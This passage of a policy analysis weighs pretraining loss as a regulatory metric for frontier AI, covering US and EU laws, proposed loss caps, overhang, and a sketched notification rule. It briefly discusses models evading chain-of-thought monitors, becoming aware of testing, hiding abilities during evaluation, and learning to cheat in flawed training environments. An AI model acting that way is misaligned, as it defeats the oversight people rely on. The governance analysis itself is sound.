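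New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and so should know what can go wrong with firms' own models. The office can write rules, so it may be able to add loss to its reporting forms without a new statute, though developers could argue that this would exceed its powers.

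*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the federal arrangement, a two-page accord that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of controls: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board receive the results. Loss would fit easily into the first layer, and the external auditor might see it. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law.

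| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Treatment of internal metrics such as loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, and the Commission can enforce it | Not named; the Commission can request them to assess compliance and could add them to Annex XIII |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Outside the law unless the developer's own framework uses them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not named; the new office might be able to add them by rule |
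| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Companies can use them in their internal controls; no agency can request them |

### Why computation thresholds lose accuracy

All three laws pick out models by training computation, which made sense when legislators drafted them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy that a regulator can track, and that scaling laws roughly predict what a given amount of computation will produce. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same approach, with one threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and another for data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

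A fixed number of operations produces more capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold annually. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 by December 2026, close to the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. In the United States, McCandlish's account implies that SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

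The AI Act lets the Commission choose models by capability, but Caputo expects the computation threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests. The AI Office has limited staff, and the threshold is a clear way to decide which models to examine. The office may not examine a capable model that falls below it.

Post-training causes a different error. Caputo warned that lawyers would have to stretch the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training computation quite far to cover reasoning models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines adopted such a broad reading, and now count post-training and the production of synthetic training data. This improves the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one used for pretraining, and the total counts them equally. It also excludes the computation a reasoning model uses to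 answer each question.

Part of Caputo's argument is out of date. The paper appeared in January 2025, when leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and it considered how regulation should adapt if pretraining stopped driving progress. OpenAI's loss has since fallen much faster than before. If a law had switched entirely to measuring post-training in 2025, regulators would have missed this. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

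### Pachocki's stopping point

Pachocki wants to use loss to set limits on developers as well as to identify models for inspection. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he admits that he doesn't know which new capabilities to expect at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. He expects today's main methods of auditing models to work less well by then, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. Developers would therefore agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Further limits would follow.

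Using loss as the metric makes more sense with this milestone than it would alone. Models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. A limit on loss would therefore hold back one of the abilities that make monitoring harder, even if loss is a poor measure of overall capability.

Such a limit would apply very soon. OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would take about 17 and 28 months. Developers would have to agree on a test, a limit and a milestone by early 2027, sooner than most legislatures would act.

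The agreement would also have to settle what happens when a forecast is wrong, since a developer learns a model's final loss only when pretraining ends. If the forecast is 0.71 and the model reaches 0.695, past the limit, the rule could require the developer to delete the model, lock it away, or use it only for safety research. A developer could instead stop at 0.705, save the checkpoint, and finish the run shortly after the limit moved.

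Deciding when to lift the limit may be even harder. Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A milestone such as "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is very open to interpretation, because a developer could call a new monitor a successor without showing that it works on a stronger model.

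Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea in an essay of 30 November 2026. They proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes them as saying that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. The pause is some evidence that a leading developer will stop voluntarily, but its rivals would have little reason to trust a limit that each company applied to itself and tested with its own code.

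### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. His reply treats the drawbacks of loss as problems that a complete system of limits would have to reduce. He objects that there is a gap between loss and capability, that loss is easy to game, and that a cap would change how developers train their models. If they can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes Anthropic's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

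A badly designed reinforcement learning exercise, or environment, can teach a model to cheat. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica writes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train models.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is plausible, but much of the ability that models gain this way appears as longer written reasoning, which people and monitors can read. A model that improves through pretraining may need to write less. Developers under a cap might therefore build models that are more likely to misbehave but easier to catch. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger.

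Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the measures could accompany Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a new model finishes training. The ability to evade monitoring is the measure closest to the danger that worries Pachocki, though a model with that ability might also hide it during the test.

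Anthropic has asked for legislation as well. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's minimum for American law includes mandatory risk assessments and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Amodei wants a federal law to set a floor and let states go further in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Pachocki's limit would apply earlier, before the developer has a finished model to test.

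### How much a cap would slow progress

If developers can keep improving models without lowering their loss, a cap will slow them only partly. Ivanov's figure of 52% is the only estimate of how partly. The 19 downloadable reasoning models behind it came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the machine. A straight-line formula predicted each model's score on the public capability index:

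score = a + b · loss + c · release date

Here a, b and c come from the fit. The value that matters is c, which shows how quickly scores rise over time among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Ivanov then applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the pace of the best models to downloadable reasoning models alone, and found that their best score rose by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is

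6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52

The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 35% to 75%. If a cap on loss had the same effect, models would need a year to make the progress they would otherwise make in a little over six months. The result changed little when Ivanov varied the method slightly. It changed more when the fit used models from only one developer, but the margins of error still included 52%.

Ivanov's doubts about applying the result to leading private models are strongest for a world with a cap. Developers with no other way to improve would put more money and talent into post-training and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. Progress could also slow down if reinforcement learning soon reached the limit of what a given base model can do. The data from the 19 models don't establish which would happen, because their developers were free to improve everything at once. OpenAI's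 history gives some reason to expect faster progress, since o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index within a year and with almost the same loss. But that jump came from the introduction of reasoning models and may not happen again.

The estimate helps to show when Kaplan's objection would be decisive. Suppose risk grows in proportion to the capability that developers add, and that each point gained through post-training is k times as risky as an ordinary point. A cap then lowers the risk that builds up over a fixed period if

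0.52 · k < 1

which means that k must be below about 1.9. At the ends of Ivanov's interval, the limit for k is about 2.9 or 1.3. Real risk won't grow this neatly, but the calculation shows that the post-training path would have to be considerably more dangerous before a cap made the next year worse. The comparison is less favourable if we ask how much risk developers have taken by the time they reach a given level of capability. A cap then does harm whenever k is above 1, unless they use the extra time to improve monitoring. Pachocki's milestone is therefore essential to the case for his limit.

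### Unused methods and the alternatives to a cap

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would not train any model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They concluded it would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. It could be one part of the system they would prefer.

Their main new concern is "overhang", improvements that developers have discovered but not yet used. A cap on loss stops a company from training a better base model, but its researchers can keep finding better methods in small experiments. If the company then breaks the limit, or the industry relaxes it, the next large run can use all of those methods at once. Someone could also steal the methods and use them without any limit.

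Based on Ivanov's figures, models would be about 6.4 points behind where they would otherwise have been after one year under a cap. If the developer made up that difference in the three months after the cap ended, while also making ordinary progress, its score would rise by about 9.7 points, almost three times the normal pace. This would happen just when the developer had a new kind of model to understand. Lifting the cap in small steps would spread the rise over a longer period.

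Policies other than limits on loss also have this problem. Companies that moved computation away from capabilities research could later move it back. If they had to wait before using a new model, the stronger model would already exist. Larsen and colleagues argue that overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the delay prevents. A cap on loss creates slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because developers can still use post-training improvements.

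That exception is also the cap's largest gap. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They still favour the proposal because an incomplete standard could later expand, but whether it does depends on politics. Companies and governments could treat the cap as sufficient and keep it in place of a better rule.

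They worry less about some problems that Pachocki raised. They think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test text. They also see no need to know exactly which loss is dangerous, because they want development to slow down now. A regulator that didn't share that view would need much better evidence for a particular number. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods, and they want an independent party to judge compliance.

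Stein-Perlman goes further and says that limiting the creation of models that are too capable or too risky is a fundamentally bad way to slow development. Research would continue under such limits and methods would accumulate, so the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computation or, as a second choice, required delays before deployment. A cap on computation would restrict experiments as well as the final run, so it would slow the discovery of new methods. Regulators could also check compliance by looking at chips and electricity, though developers would still have an incentive to label capabilities research as something else. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone can't be enough, and would begin by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

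### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has already made a judgement about its own pace that carries formal consequences. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

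The filing came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In August, the company had still described AI's contribution as less than a factor of two. Given the timing, outside scrutiny may have affected the decision, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion from its own new data. Counting expectations makes the rule more useful as a warning, because the company doesn't have to wait for a noisy estimate to move from 1.97 to 2.00. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

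*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes commitments in the February 2026 version of this policy. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports why it is continuing to develop and deploy its models. If that reasoning rests partly on how little risk the company adds to what others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An independent party must review the report if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Under the policy, Anthropic can signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

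The commitments that GovAI describes are closer to a notification rule than to a hard limit. They require explanation, approval and review, but leave the decision with the company. This probably makes it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic might have judged its expectations differently if meeting the threshold had required it to stop training just before selling shares. Its statement is therefore decent evidence that developers will report an unwelcome judgement when the consequences are mild, but not that they would do so under a hard limit.

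### Corroboration, notification or a hard limit

Most objections to a cap do not apply when a regulator uses loss only to corroborate other evidence. Nobody has to stop, so no unused methods build up and developers have no new reason to favour reinforcement learning. Differences between companies' tests matter little if the regulator follows each series separately. The European Commission could begin with targeted requests for released models, while American agencies would have to rely on what companies choose to give them. The weakness is that a regulator may collect a worrying number and do nothing, as JPMorgan's regulator did with the emails about its new risk model.

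A notification rule deals with that by requiring somebody to act. It also holds up reasonably well against Kaplan's objection, provided loss isn't the only trigger. If developers move their effort into reinforcement learning, a capability index will pick up the change. Developers will have some incentive to avoid an inspection, but far less than to avoid a halt. Notification would not satisfy Stein-Perlman or Larsen and colleagues, since it slows nobody down, but it would give a government the information it needed to decide whether to slow developers down.

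The case for a hard limit on loss alone is weak at present. Developers have no common test, no agreed milestone and no independent judge, and the only estimate of the effect comes from downloadable models. The limit would also push developers towards a stage of training that may be harder to make safe. These objections don't rule out a limit that covers loss, finished capability and research computation together. Someone who thinks AI may take over its own development within a year could reasonably prefer a flawed limit now to a sound one later. But the flawed limit's wording would be easy to evade, so the regulator would be relying on companies to follow its intent.

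### A sketch of a notification rule

A workable rule could compare each new model with models from the same developer that the regulator has already examined. The developer would have to notify the regulator if any of these conditions held:

L ≤ 0.97 · L_min

I ≥ I_max + 5

C ≥ 2 · C_max

L is the new model's pretraining loss, I is its score on a capability index, and C is all the computation used to train it, including post-training. L_min, I_max and C_max are the lowest loss, highest score and largest amount of computation among the models already examined. A developer with no examined model would enter the system when it planned a training run of more than 10^25 operations. The values of 3%, five points and double the computation are illustrative, and a regulator would have to adjust them with experience.

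Comparing a developer's models with its own past models avoids most of the problems of comparing companies. It also prevents a developer from avoiding notice by making many small steps, because new models are compared with the last examined ones until the total change is large enough. The table applies the loss and index conditions to the companies' published figures, assuming the regulator had already examined the earlier models listed.

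| New model | Change from the lowest loss examined | Change from the highest index score examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, after GPT-4o | None | 15.5 points higher | Notice because of the index |
| GPT-4.5, after GPT-4o and o1 | 3.1% lower | 5.5 points lower | Notice because of the loss |
| o3, after GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 | 3.0% higher | 6.5 points higher | Notice because of the index |
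| Claude Fable 5.1, after Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% lower | 4.7 points higher | No notice |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, after GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.8% lower | Not published | Notice because of the loss |

The loss condition alone would have missed o1 and o3, and the index condition alone would have missed GPT-4.5. The loss condition also flags OpenAI's unreleased model before anyone has published an index score for it. Five examples can't show that the values are right, especially since it is easy to choose values that fit known examples.

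The three measurements become available at different times, so the developer would check the rule more than once. Before a large run, it would use the planned computation and the loss forecast from its small models. When pretraining ended, it would use the measured loss. It would calculate the index before its staff began using the finished model widely, because a model can speed up research inside the company long before customers see it. The developer would calculate the index again after any substantial further training.

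One condition is enough to trigger a notice because a false alarm costs little. If each index score has a standard error of two points, a new model that is really eight points better will appear less than five points better about 14% of the time, while one that is no better will appear at least five points better about 4% of the time. The regulator has further chances to notice the stronger model through the loss and the computation. A hard limit would need several measurements to agree before anyone had to halt, because a false alarm could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

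Training would continue after a notice, and the regulator would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request the supporting records, have an auditor repeat the loss measurement, and test the model for specific dangers. Kaplan's measures of evading monitoring and speeding up research belong at this stage. METR's experience suggests the evidence on research speed is too ambiguous to trigger anything automatically, but an evaluator inside the company could investigate the cause. The notice should also say how the developer divides its computation. Anthropic expects its own measurements to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown, so this information would help show whether they were doing so.

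The regulator's workload looks manageable. Epoch AI's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so a developer that kept up with the trend would send about three notices a year under the index condition, and five such developers would send about 17. If every notice led to a study as large as METR's at Anthropic, the regulator would need about ten full-time specialists, but it could give many of the notices a shorter review.

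The values would need regular revision. As a developer's loss approaches its floor, a 3% fall represents more and more progress, so the condition would become too lenient. The doubling of computation would also matter less if efficiency kept improving. A legislature could write the three measurements into law and let the regulator change the values once a year, provided it published its reasons. The European Union could come close to this by adding loss and an index to Annex XIII. In the United States, developers could adopt the rule through the White House accord, but until a statute required the notices, any company could stop sending them.
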